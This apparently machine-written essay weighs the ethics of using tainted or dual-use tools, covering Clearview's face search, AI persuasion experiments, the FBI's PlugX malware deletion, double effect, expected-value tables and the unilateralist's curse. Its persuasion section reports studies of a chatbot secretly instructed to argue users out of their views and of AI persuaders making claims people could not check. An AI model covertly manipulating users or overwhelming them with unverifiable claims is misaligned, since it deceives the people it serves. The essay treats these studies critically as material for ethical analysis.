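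Historians have since disputed the story about Moses, but the disagreement doesn't depend on that story and is partly about words. Pitt can agree that a tall bus won't fit under a low bridge and still attribute the prejudice to the planner. For an adopter, the more practical question is whether the good use depends on the part that wrongs people. A scalpel's usefulness in surgery, for example, doesn't depend on anyone having used one as a weapon.

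Hähnel sorts theories of dual use along similar lines. Determinists look at a thing's own properties, intentionalists look only at what the user means to do, and social contextualists look at the setting in which people use it. He defends the contextualist view but borrows from the others, and he accepts that some things are especially easy to misuse whatever their makers intended. That last point seems right, because a pure intentionalist has to treat a coffee machine and a database of faces as the same sort of thing, even though the database is easier to misuse.

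### How Clearview built its face search

The best-known face-search tool belongs to Clearview AI, an American company founded in 2017. Bergengruen's *Ukraine’s ‘Secret Weapon’ Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company* describes how it works. The company copied billions of public photographs from websites and social media without asking the people in them, and ran the faces through a recognition algorithm. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger, and the software returns matching photographs with links to the pages they came from, which often give the person's name, home town and social media accounts.

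By late 2023 the collection held 40 billion images, about five for every person on Earth. The headline of Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article from June 2026, gives the figure as 60 billion faces.

Pitt's view fits the matching algorithm, which is fairly neutral. After an earthquake, the relief agency could ask families to send photographs of missing relatives and match patients against those. The software would work in the same way, and everyone who supplied a picture would have agreed to the search. Winner's view fits the scraped collection, which is useful only if it includes people who never volunteered. Whoever holds it can identify almost anyone, while the people in it gain no similar power.

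The consensual version, which searches families' photographs, would miss some people, such as a child whose whole family died or a patient nobody is looking for. The agency should therefore judge the benefit of the scraped tool by how many people it finds that the consensual version would miss.

### What it did in Ukraine

The strongest case for Clearview comes from Ukraine. Days after Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022, Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, offered the Ukrainian government free access and training. The company's collection already included more than two billion images from Russian social media. According to Bergengruen, Ukrainian officials used Clearview over the next 20 months to identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials, as well as people who had lost their documents.

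The prosecutor's office for Crimea also used it to look for children whom Russians had taken from Ukrainian orphanages and shelters. The office compared the children's pictures with family photographs on Russian social media. It identified 198 of the children, confirmed that they were in Russia or Russian-held territory, and found out who had adopted them. Identifying a child does not by itself bring the child home. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could have done this using only volunteered photographs, because the adoptive parents would not have volunteered theirs.

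Ton-That has also promoted the tool for finding child abusers and rescuing victims of trafficking. This use is plausible for the same reason as in Ukraine, since an abuser will not provide a photograph either. But a chief executive's account is weak evidence of how many children the tool has helped, or how many of them the police would have found without it.

The good uses in Ukraine came with serious risks to other people. The interior ministry put the names of dead Russian soldiers on a public website so that their families could find them. Ukraine had run roughly 350,000 searches by late 2023. Clearview says its algorithm is 99.85% accurate, and if that figure applied to every search, about 525 of the results would be wrong. Photographs of burned or damaged faces are probably harder to match than average. A wrong result could lead a family to believe that a living son is dead, or lead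 to the arrest of an innocent person as a collaborator.

### What regulators and courts have decided

Authorities in Austria, France, Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom have found Clearview's conduct illegal. But the British case shows why it is difficult to enforce those decisions against a company based in the United States.

In May 2022 Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to stop using UK residents' data and delete what it held. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) explains that the regulator objected to the company scraping residents' images for a database that any customer could search. A tribunal overturned the decision in 2023. According to Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR*, it held that British data-protection law did not cover work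 done solely for foreign police and security agencies.

The Upper Tribunal reversed that in October 2025. It held in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) that the law can apply to a company whose data processing relates to someone else's monitoring of people's behaviour, even if the company does no monitoring itself. This makes it harder for the builder to argue that only its customers monitor people.

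Clearview appealed again, and *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) gives the hearing dates as 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company argued that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. The appeal concerns only whether the regulator had the power to act. If Clearview loses, the lower tribunal still has to decide whether the fine was justified, more than four years after the regulator imposed it.

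In the United States, people whose photographs Clearview had used reached a settlement that tied their compensation to the company's future value. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US* reports that the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, partly because the plaintiffs might get nothing if that value fell. The settlement would also have given the victims a financial interest in the success of the company that had wronged them. A federal appeals court threw it out in July 2026, calling its benefits "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

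So the relief agency cannot assume that somebody has already compensated the people in the photographs. It may also be unable to buy Clearview's tool, since the company is largely barred from selling access to private companies in the United States. The agency might have to ask a government to run its searches, which would then learn who the patients were.

### Whether the war made Clearview respectable

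Critics accuse Clearview of using the war to improve its image, and Ton-That has more or less agreed that it could. He told Bergengruen that the technology "only really is appreciated in times of crisis", and he expected its use in Ukraine to win over people who found the company creepy. Free access cost the company little compared with the advertising value of the government's gratitude. Officials gave him military medals and letters of thanks, which he had framed.

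It is less clear whether it worked. Clearview already had more than 600 law-enforcement customers before the war, including the FBI and the US immigration agency ICE, so its use in Ukraine cannot explain why they adopted it. Britain fined the company three months after the invasion, when the Ukrainian successes were already in the news. American agencies have kept using the tool, but immigration officials have their own reasons to want face recognition, and nobody has shown that events in Kyiv influenced the agencies' decisions.

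The company's product is also changing. Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that the company has tested a prototype that goes beyond matching a face and looks for the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases and associates. A relief agency that endorsed the tool for finding lost children would be associated with whatever the company sold next.

### AI that out-argues people

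Persuasion is harder to classify than face search because changing someone's mind is not normally wrong. Safety campaigners do it as part of their job, though AI has now become better at it than they are.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who chose the issues and had paid time to prepare.

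The AI systems moved people by about 13 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. Elite debaters moved them by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary members of the public by 4.7. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

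The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

These results don't mean that a chatbot can quietly change what its users believe. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested that directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the usual features and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants spent eight weeks with a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever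 the subject came up naturally. Others used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change on the attitude scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's views vary. The covert effect on the attitude scale was statistically significant, but the 1-point change in support was not.

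Covert persuasion failed mainly because the chatbot had few openings for it. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to influence never saw a mention. But people whose earlier chats suggested many openings saw more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with few, and changed their minds no more. A passing remark is much weaker than a real argument. Some users also noticed the persuasion, and compared with people who had the ordinary chatbot, they rated theirs as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

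### Whether a safety campaign may use it

Suppose the safety institute wants the public to support limits on AI development. Covert persuasion fails the same test as the scraped collection, because it works only by misleading users into thinking the assistant is simply answering their questions. An open conversation does not need to mislead them, and in this experiment it was about ten times as effective.

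One might reply that an open conversation reaches only people who agree to have it. Let *s* be the covert effect averaged over all users, *o* the effect of an open conversation, and *f* the share of users who accept one. The open campaign changes opinion more in total when

*f* > *s* / *o*

On the attitude scale, this is 0.034/0.36, or about 9%. If more than roughly one user in ten would have the open conversation, and would respond as the paid participants did, secrecy gains the campaign nothing. That share may be hard to reach. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that only about 6% of American conversations with Claude touch on politics, policy or social issues, though that counts conversations, not people. The two effects were also measured at different times, one immediately after a conversation and the other at the end of eight weeks.

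Even so, the calculation gives a campaigner very little reason to hide the use of AI. The covert method would add only people who would have declined to talk, and overriding their refusal is what makes it objectionable. Admitting that an AI wrote the message may not weaken it either. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which such labels did not make policy messages less persuasive.

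A campaign could be open about using AI and still win by making more claims than people had time to check. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. A safety campaign that won this way would be doing on a small scale what it warns about.

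The campaign can remedy this by making the AI write short messages at human speed, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. The AI would lose a bit less than a third of its effect but still match the coached debaters. Staff would have about 12 claims per conversation to check instead of 37, which they might manage for the arguments that come up most often.

The institute would still depend on the builder. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that build persuasive models can decide which positions those models will argue for. A campaign to restrain Anthropic that used Claude to talk to voters would, in effect, need Anthropic's permission for every argument. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with richer opponents, but only if those opponents do not buy more of it.

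Finally, people may dislike AI outreach even when it changes their minds. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that most research on AI persuasion leaves aside whether the public regards it as legitimate. An institute that depends on its reputation should find out whether the public accepts AI outreach before using it.

### Deleting malware with its own command

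The clearest example of using an attack tool for protection involved PlugX, a non-AI program that gives hackers control of other people's computers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the Chinese government paid the hacking group Mustang Panda to develop one version. The group used it against governments, businesses and Chinese dissidents, and most owners of infected computers did not know it was there.

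The French security company Sekoia.io discovered that a command could make this version of PlugX delete itself. Working with French police, the FBI tested the command and confirmed that it did not interfere with the computers' normal functions or collect the contents of files. It then obtained nine warrants from a federal court, starting in August 2024, and removed the program from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, and the department announced the operation later that month. The FBI arranged for internet providers to tell the owners.

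This is repurposing in the strict sense, since the FBI used the hackers' control channel against their own program. The operation only hurt the program's builder. But the FBI also sent commands to thousands of private computers without asking their owners, which is normally a crime.

The FBI's operation is easier to defend than the face search for two reasons. First, the FBI entered the computers of the people it was protecting, most of whom would presumably have agreed if anyone had been able to ask. A face search intrudes on the people in the collection for somebody else's benefit. Second, the FBI had to persuade a judge, and each warrant had an end date. A relief agency that decides for itself that its emergency is serious enough has no such check.

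One can still object that the owners learned about the operation only afterwards, so they had no chance to argue before the judge. Warning them first might have been slow and might have alerted the hackers. But almost any secret search could be defended on those grounds, so they should not become a general excuse for acting without notice.

The security charity could not lawfully have done this alone, even with good intentions. If it discovered a similar command in a criminal program, it would be sensible to do as Sekoia.io did and take the discovery to the police. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that the wider campaign cleaned computers in ten countries under a legal framework set up for the purpose.

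AI would make this kind of operation harder to approve. The FBI could test one fixed command and tell the court exactly what it did, but a judge would have much less to examine if an AI agent chose its own steps inside each computer.

### What such tools do to the people who use them

Profiting from another's wrong may also harm the person who does it. Barrera (2011), in *Hard complicity I*, reports a warning from Kaveny, who named this category, that "intimacy with evil" endangers a person's character through "seepage" and "self-deception". Someone who relies on a wrongdoer's work may gradually absorb the wrongdoer's outlook, and has a motive to believe that the wrong was not so bad.

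The obvious reply is that closeness to wrongdoing can't be enough to corrupt people, because many decent people work close to it. Detectives and prison doctors do, and a safety institute's staff spend their days reading the worst things that models produce. Nobody seriously suspects that surgeons who consult Pernkopf's atlas become more sympathetic to Nazism.

Unlike a surgeon's use of the atlas, using a face-search tool gives someone power over other people, and the temptation this creates has little to do with admiring the builder. An official who has found a missing child in ten seconds will naturally think of the tool the next time they have a stranger to identify. Kaveny's warning is more convincing for tools like this, where each use makes the next one easier to justify.

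People who make a broader argument usually cite the poet Audre Lorde, who said in a 1979 speech at a feminist conference in New York that "the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house". She thought such tools might let people beat the master at his own game for a while but would not bring real change. Lorde was criticising white academic feminists for leaving out Black, poor and lesbian women, so her argument applies only loosely to software.

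Her argument does not apply to the relief agency, which is trying to find children rather than dismantle anything. It is more troubling for a campaign against manipulative AI. If the institute wins a vote because its chatbot was more persuasive than the other side's, it may get its law but also strengthen the idea that the side with the best AI should win.

But the claim is false as a universal rule. Frederick Douglass learned his first letters from the wife of a man who held him in slavery, and used his literacy to fight slavery. PlugX is an almost literal counterexample, since the police used the hackers' own command to dismantle part of their network, although the hackers remained free to build another. Whether a tool can serve the opposite end depends on the tool, which is roughly what Winner said.

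### Evidence of drift

In practice, these worries are about drift, where people adopt a tool for an emergency and then keep finding new reasons to use it. Ukraine is the best-documented case. *Seeing Through the Fog of War*, an early account based on New York Times reporting, can be compared with Bergengruen's figures from late 2023.

| Ukraine's use of Clearview | Early in the war | Late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
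| Agencies | 5 | 18 |
| Users | 200 accounts | More than 1,500 officials |
| Searches so far | More than 5,000 | At least 350,000 |

The later total is seventy times the first 5,000 searches, but it covers 20 months. If the first 5,000 took about a month, the average monthly rate rose by a factor of three or four. Growth alone is also not drift, because a useful tool should spread in a long war, and more soldiers to identify means more searches.

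The change in purpose is better evidence. Officials first used the tool to identify invading soldiers and the dead. They then used it at checkpoints, on suspected collaborators and on business owners who still worked with Russian companies, and later in cases unrelated to the war, such as identifying drug dealers. The head of the IT department at the State Bureau of Investigation called it "an integral part of our work", and the digital minister proposed using the company's technology in customs and banking. None of these uses is obviously wicked, but the argument for using the tool to save a country from invasion does not extend to catching drug dealers.

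The Ukrainian human-rights lawyer Tetiana Avdieieva fears that the authorities could later use the tool against activists. Juan Espindola, a researcher in Mexico, expects governments to keep finding justifications for using it after the fighting stops. Defenders of the tool can reply that Ukraine's parliament and courts could restrict it in peacetime, and that it would be strange to leave abducted children unidentified because of what an official might do years later.

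American evidence is thinner. Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was already using Clearview months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations. Finding missing people is an excellent reason to want the tool, but the public learned of that reason only after the bureau had begun using it. The Department of Justice described the PlugX operation as one of several recent technical operations against Chinese and Russian hackers. Court-approved intervention in private computers may be becoming routine too, although it is less worrying because a judge approves it each time.

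This evidence comes from individual cases, and cases of drift attract more attention than agencies that bought a tool, used it for its stated purpose and stopped. Nobody seems to have followed a group of adopters over time to see how many widened their use. The Ukrainian record shows that drift can happen within two years, under a government with sympathetic aims, but the relief agency cannot use it to estimate its own chance of drifting. The agency could at least write down what it wants the tool for before the first search, since its original purpose will be much harder to remember honestly after long use.

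## Combining the considerations: constraints, expected value and safeguards

A relief agency that has written down why it wants a face-search tool still has to decide whether that purpose justifies the searches. It can ask whether the searches break a constraint, which is a limit on how people may pursue even good ends. Or it can estimate the good and harm each option might do, weight them by their probability, and choose the option with the highest total, called its expected value.

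### The conditions of double effect

The doctrine of double effect, which Unterreiner used to defend campaigners who gain from the injustice they fight, is a constraint on causing harm. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who thought that no private person may intend to kill, but that someone who kills an attacker in self-defence may intend only to stay alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the traditional conditions under which someone may do a thing that has both a good and a bad effect:

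1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

Many versions add that the person must try to keep the harm small. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued that this means accepting extra risk, or giving up some of the benefit, to protect the people who might be harmed.

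The safety institute's subscription meets most of these conditions easily. Buying software is harmless in itself, the institute wants to find security holes, and the company's next model plays no part in finding them. The remaining questions are whether the protection is important enough and whether a less harmful tool would do. But if a customer subscribes to help the least reckless company win the race, the company's growth is the means to that end, so the customer can't call it a side effect if it is harmful.

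The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke doubts that dual-use cases are typical cases of double effect. Her example of a typical case, in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), is a driver whose brakes have failed and who swerves away from some children and towards a pedestrian. The harm to the pedestrian is direct and very likely. When a scientist publishes research that others could turn into a weapon, the harm is uncertain and depends on what someone else decides to do.

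Uniacke's closest comparison is a bartender who takes due care but knows that some customer will almost certainly drive home drunk one day. She thinks the bartender must answer for this, because people who give someone the means or opportunity to do wrong, and could reasonably foresee the wrongdoing, are accountable for it. She thinks they also have a stronger duty than others to try to prevent it.

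The institute can foresee that the company will train a stronger model, but its subscription is a weaker contribution than the drink a bartender serves. One more drink may be enough to make a customer drunk, whereas one institute's fees are neither enough to train a model nor necessary for it. Still, on Uniacke's account, a customer who does contribute should do more than regret it. The institute could press the company, as a customer, for better safeguards.

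Judgements about intention are also not entirely neutral. The encyclopedia describes research by Joshua Knobe, who found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Someone who dislikes an AI company may therefore say that its customers intend to fund the race, while an admirer may call the same effect incidental.

The traditional conditions fit the face-search tool badly because the relief agency doesn't intend any harm to the people in the photographs. The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a version that handles this better, in which harm is harder to justify when it comes from deliberately involving people in one's plans, even if one doesn't intend the harm. Every search of the scraped collection involves people in this way without their consent. A large enough benefit could still justify the search under Quinn's version, but it would have to be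 larger than the benefit needed to justify a harm that was only a side effect.

### How expected value works

In another chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's book, the philosopher Thomas Douglas sets out the expected-value method. For each option, one lists the possible outcomes and the ways they could combine, multiplies the value of each combination by its probability, and adds up the results. On this method, the best option is the one with the highest total.

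His example is a scientist who might learn how to make a flu virus spread through the air between people. The work has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5% chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000. The expected gain is 2,500 lives and the expected loss is 5,000, so the scientist should not do the work. If the chance of an attack were below 2.5%, the expected gain would exceed the expected loss, and the scientist should do it.

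Douglas considers six criticisms of this method and asks how much of it would survive if they were all correct. Two are that no single scale measures everything important and that the probabilities are often guesses. One can answer both by treating the total as an imperfect guide and sometimes overruling it. Two more are that people bias their estimates and that careful estimates take a lot of effort. These are reasons to use rules of thumb or leave the calculation to a committee, but expected value could still be the standard for judging the rules.

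The last two criticisms challenge the standard itself. It may be reasonable to avoid a gamble even when its average result is as good as playing safe, and it may matter whether someone intends a harm or only makes it possible for another person to cause it. Douglas suggests that one could give extra weight to some outcomes for these reasons. He defends expected value only as a starting point, which people may depart from if they have a good argument. This conclusion is modest, but it can at least help an adopter find out what the disagreement is about.

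### A case on which the two methods disagree

In October 2019 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) bought two licences for Clearview's face search tool. The force told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2021) that it had used the tool to identify two child victims. Expected value seems to favour those searches, because each one does very little extra harm to anyone in Clearview's collection, and identifying an abused child may do an enormous amount of good.

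The commissioner nevertheless found that the RCMP had broken the law. According to the office's report to Parliament, *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021), a government institution may not collect personal information from a company that gathered it unlawfully. This rule is a constraint that applies even when breaking it helps police rescue a child. The RCMP rejected the finding and said that having to check whether its suppliers complied with the law would be an unreasonable burden.

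The two methods disagree less about the RCMP's use of Clearview as a whole. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the force had run hundreds of searches through at least 19 accounts and could not satisfactorily explain the vast majority of those searches. Someone who cares only about results could object to that too. But the two methods would still disagree if the RCMP had searched only for abused children.

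Douglas's suggestion about extra weight can show how large such a disagreement is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a set of searches does 100 units of good and 20 units of harm to the people in the collection. On expected value alone, the searches are justified. A follower of Quinn might multiply the harm because the searches use those people without their consent, and would reject the searches if the multiplier were above five. Someone who treats consent as an absolute constraint would reject them whatever the figures were.

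### The comparison written out

The considerations from the earlier sections can go into one sum:

value of adopting = *B* − *A* − *F* − *D* − *N*

*B* is the protective benefit minus the price of the tool. Protection that comes too late to meet the danger adds little to *B*. *A* is the harm done by helping the builder, *F* is the expected loss from hidden faults, and *D* is the expected loss from dependence. *N* is the harm from normalising the tool, which makes it easier for other people to use the same kind of tool badly.

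Each term is the difference between this tool and the next-best one. If the institute would otherwise buy from an equally reckless rival, *A* is about zero, because the institute would help a reckless company either way.

The figures in the table are invented. Each is the amount, in dollars per year, that the adopter thinks it would be worth paying to get the benefit or prevent the harm. The safety institute is considering the paid service and would otherwise run a weaker model on its own machines. The research group that studies deception is considering the downloaded model, but could use another open-weight model from a builder it trusts more.

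| Term | Paid service | Verdict flips if | Downloaded model | Verdict flips if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective benefit (*B*) | 60,000 | below 28,000 | 25,000 | below 17,500 |
| Help to the builder (*A*) | 3,000 | above 35,000 | 500 | above 8,000 |
| Hidden faults (*F*) | 10,000 | above 42,000 | 15,000 | above 22,500 |
| Dependence (*D*) | 10,000 | above 42,000 | 1,000 | above 8,500 |
| Normalising (*N*) | 5,000 | above 37,000 | 1,000 | above 8,500 |
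| **Value of adopting** | **32,000** | | **7,500** | |

For the paid service, the institute spends $50,000 a year on fees and uses Dickens' median estimate of 6 cents of harm per dollar. It estimates a 2% chance of a fault that would cost $500,000 and a 10% chance of losing access, which would cost $100,000. For the downloaded model, the group estimates a 5% chance that one of its peculiarities will ruin a study worth $300,000.

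The "Verdict flips if" columns show how far each figure could move, with the others fixed, before the answer changed. Sunstein (2014) describes a similar approach to regulation, in which officials who cannot measure a benefit ask how high it would have to be to justify the rule. An adopter who can't estimate a figure can likewise ask whether it could plausibly be past the point where the verdict flips.

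With the paid service, the help to the builder, *A*, could easily be large enough to reverse the verdict. Using Dickens' mean instead of the median would be enough, since it raises *A* to $43,500 and brings the total to minus $8,500. The verdict would also reverse if the next-best tool improved enough to erase slightly more than half of the institute's advantage.

With the downloaded model, the group should worry most about hidden faults. The decision would reverse if the chance of a ruined study rose from 5% to 7.5%, a difference nobody could estimate reliably. Help to the builder would have to be 16 times as large to reverse it. The group would therefore learn more from testing this version of the model, or repeating a key experiment on another one, than from arguing about the firm's prestige. It should also look closely at the alternative, since a fall of only 30% in the benefit would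 make the other model the better choice.

The figure for hidden faults is probably too low in both cases. In his chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's book, the psychologist Michael Smithson describes a classic experiment in which people estimated the probabilities of different reasons a car might not start. They gave a cause a higher probability when it was listed by name than when it fell under a category for everything else. An adopter who lists three possible faults will likewise tend to underestimate the chance of one that is not on the list.

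The table treats a 2% chance of a $500,000 loss as equal to a certain cost of $10,000. A small institute might not survive that loss, so it could also reasonably consider the risk worse than the certain cost. The staff who want the tool shouldn't be the only people who fill in the numbers. Writing the numbers down at least lets a colleague ask where the 2% came from. A single $20 subscription doesn't justify this much work.

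### When several organisations decide separately

Suppose that five organisations are each considering a step that would in fact be a mistake, and that each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. There is therefore a 67% chance that at least one goes ahead. With *N* organisations and a chance *p* of error for each, the general formula is

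1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. When anyone can act alone, the most optimistic judge effectively decides for everybody, even if nobody is selfish or biased. One example in the paper is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same, but it took only one who thought a few rabbits could do little harm.

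Suggested remedies include sharing information, deferring to existing institutions and taking a vote. If the five organisations followed a majority vote, a mistake would require at least three of them to be wrong at once, and the chance of one would fall from 67% to about 6%.

That improvement depends on their errors being independent. An earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), acknowledged that real actors often have overlapping information. AI safety organisations read the same papers and ask the same experts for advice. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of error would be 20% with or without a vote.

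An organisation can also correct for the curse on its own. If it seems to be the only one in favour, it should ask what the others noticed. But as *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explains, this reasoning undermines itself if everyone uses it. If the others are all holding back only because they expect to be alone, their inaction is no evidence about the idea's merits. The mathematical solution is for each actor to act on a favourable judgement only some of the time, about 15% in an example with 15 actors who are each right 75% of the time. A director would probably struggle to justify this to a board, and the post's calculations show that a majority vote reduces mistakes much faster.

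The 67% figure matters only when one adopter is enough to do the harm. If one of five charities wrongly trains its fraud filter on the gang's program, that charity's users get a worse filter until it switches back, and the other four charities are unaffected. The harm from subscriptions adds up, but on the same assumptions an average of one organisation in the five would subscribe by mistake, and it would contribute only its own fees. Advice from the others might still help, but there is little reason to give them a vote on the decision.

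The argument for a shared decision is much stronger when the first adopter changes things for everyone and nobody can reverse the change. A charity that published the gang's program would give it to every other gang. A relief agency that let a face-search company advertise its endorsement would make the company more respectable even if four other agencies had refused. Bostrom and colleagues say that the unilateralist's curse is milder for reversible acts, although undoing a mistake still has drawbacks.

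Existing institutions also catch many errors. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects and should probably pass it on, because later trials exist to find such problems. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three categories.

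The curse applies to refusal too. If a boycott works only when all five organisations take part, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly leaving, the boycott has a 67% chance of failing. Before adopting a tool, an organisation should therefore check whether doing so would break a joint refusal that others depend on.

It is less clear who should vote. If five relief agencies voted among themselves, they would leave out everyone in the face-search collection. Bostrom and colleagues discuss including everyone a decision affects. That would be fairer, but nobody can poll billions of people after an earthquake, so a privacy regulator might have to represent them.

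Voting can also stop people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone more generally. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may simply remember the successes better than the failures. Neither side has counted the cases, so the dispute is hard to settle. But Ellsberg's example is a poor guide to adopting AI tools, because he was exposing what powerful people had hidden, while an adopter usually wants to use something powerful.

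### What safeguards can and cannot fix

| Safeguard | Objection it answers | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model locally | The builder can read requests, change the model or cut off access | Faults already in the copy |
| Use it only where people can check the output | Hidden faults | Help to the builder, and the time spent checking |
| Keep an alternative ready | Dependence | Every other objection |
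| Disclose the use | Secrecy towards the people affected | The harm itself |
| Compensate those wronged | Profiting from a past wrong | Missing consent, and new wrongs |
| Get outside authorisation | The adopter judges its own case | Mistakes by the authority |
| Set a date for review | Drift and outdated reasons | Harm before that date |

The two methods treat safeguards differently. On an expected-value view, a safeguard is worth having if it saves more than it costs. If the institute pays $3,000 a year to keep a downloaded model ready, and this cuts its expected cost of dependence from $10,000 to $2,000, it gains a net $5,000. A safeguard that costs the institute $6,000 and prevents $5,000 of harm to other people fails this test. Walzer's condition may still require it, since he thinks people should bear some cost themselves to avoid harming others.

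Running a model locally does not help when the objection is to how the tool works. A face-search company could install its whole collection of photographs on the relief agency's own computers, but the agency would still be searching photographs of people who never agreed to it. It would also have to protect the photographs from theft.

Limiting a model to work that people can check is most useful where checking is quick, as with formal proofs. When a model judges whether another model is deceptive, careful checking may take nearly as long as doing the work by hand, which would remove most of the benefit.

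Disclosure can work against the other safeguards. The Vienna Protocol made it a condition of using Pernkopf's atlas, but Pernkopf is dead, so disclosure can't help his career. A company that is still operating can turn a critic's disclosure into publicity. The critic can reduce this risk by publishing its reasons for using the company's AI together with its objections, and by refusing to let the company quote one without the other.

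Compensation may satisfy authors whose books a company copied, but paying people whose faces are in a face-search database does not end the intrusion while the searches continue.

Outside authorisation is the best answer to an adopter's bias in its own favour, provided the authority is really independent of the adopter. The RCMP's *Response to the Report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner* describes a central programme that the force created in March 2021 to evaluate, approve and track new tools. This should prevent officers from opening trial accounts that nobody knows about, but the reviewers work for the same organisation as the officers who want the tool.

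European law goes further for live face recognition in public places. Under the European Commission's *Recital 35*, each police use should be specifically authorised by a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding, normally in advance, with exceptions for urgent cases. This is only a model for the relief agency, which is not a police force and would be searching stored photographs. The agency would need a similar exception, because it can't wait a week for permission to identify an unconscious patient. It could agree the rules with a regulator before an earthquake and report each search afterwards.

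A review date is useful mainly if permission to use the AI expires unless someone renews it, as the FBI's warrants did in the PlugX operation. At each review, the institute should recalculate the expected value with new figures, starting with the terms that would need to change least to reverse the decision.

The relief agency could combine several of these safeguards by searching only for unconscious patients and lost children, having a trained person check every match, and losing access 30 days after the earthquake. The RCMP has told Canada's parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that face recognition must be targeted, limited in time and verified by trained experts. These safeguards would greatly reduce false matches and drift, but the people in the collection would still not have agreed to take part. The Canadian commissioner's report warns that in some cases no amount of protection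 will reduce the harm enough. An agency that treats consent as an absolute constraint should therefore refuse the tool whatever safeguards come with it. One that allows exceptions should ask how many people the tool would identify that a search of families' photographs would miss, and whether that is enough to justify using everyone else's photographs.
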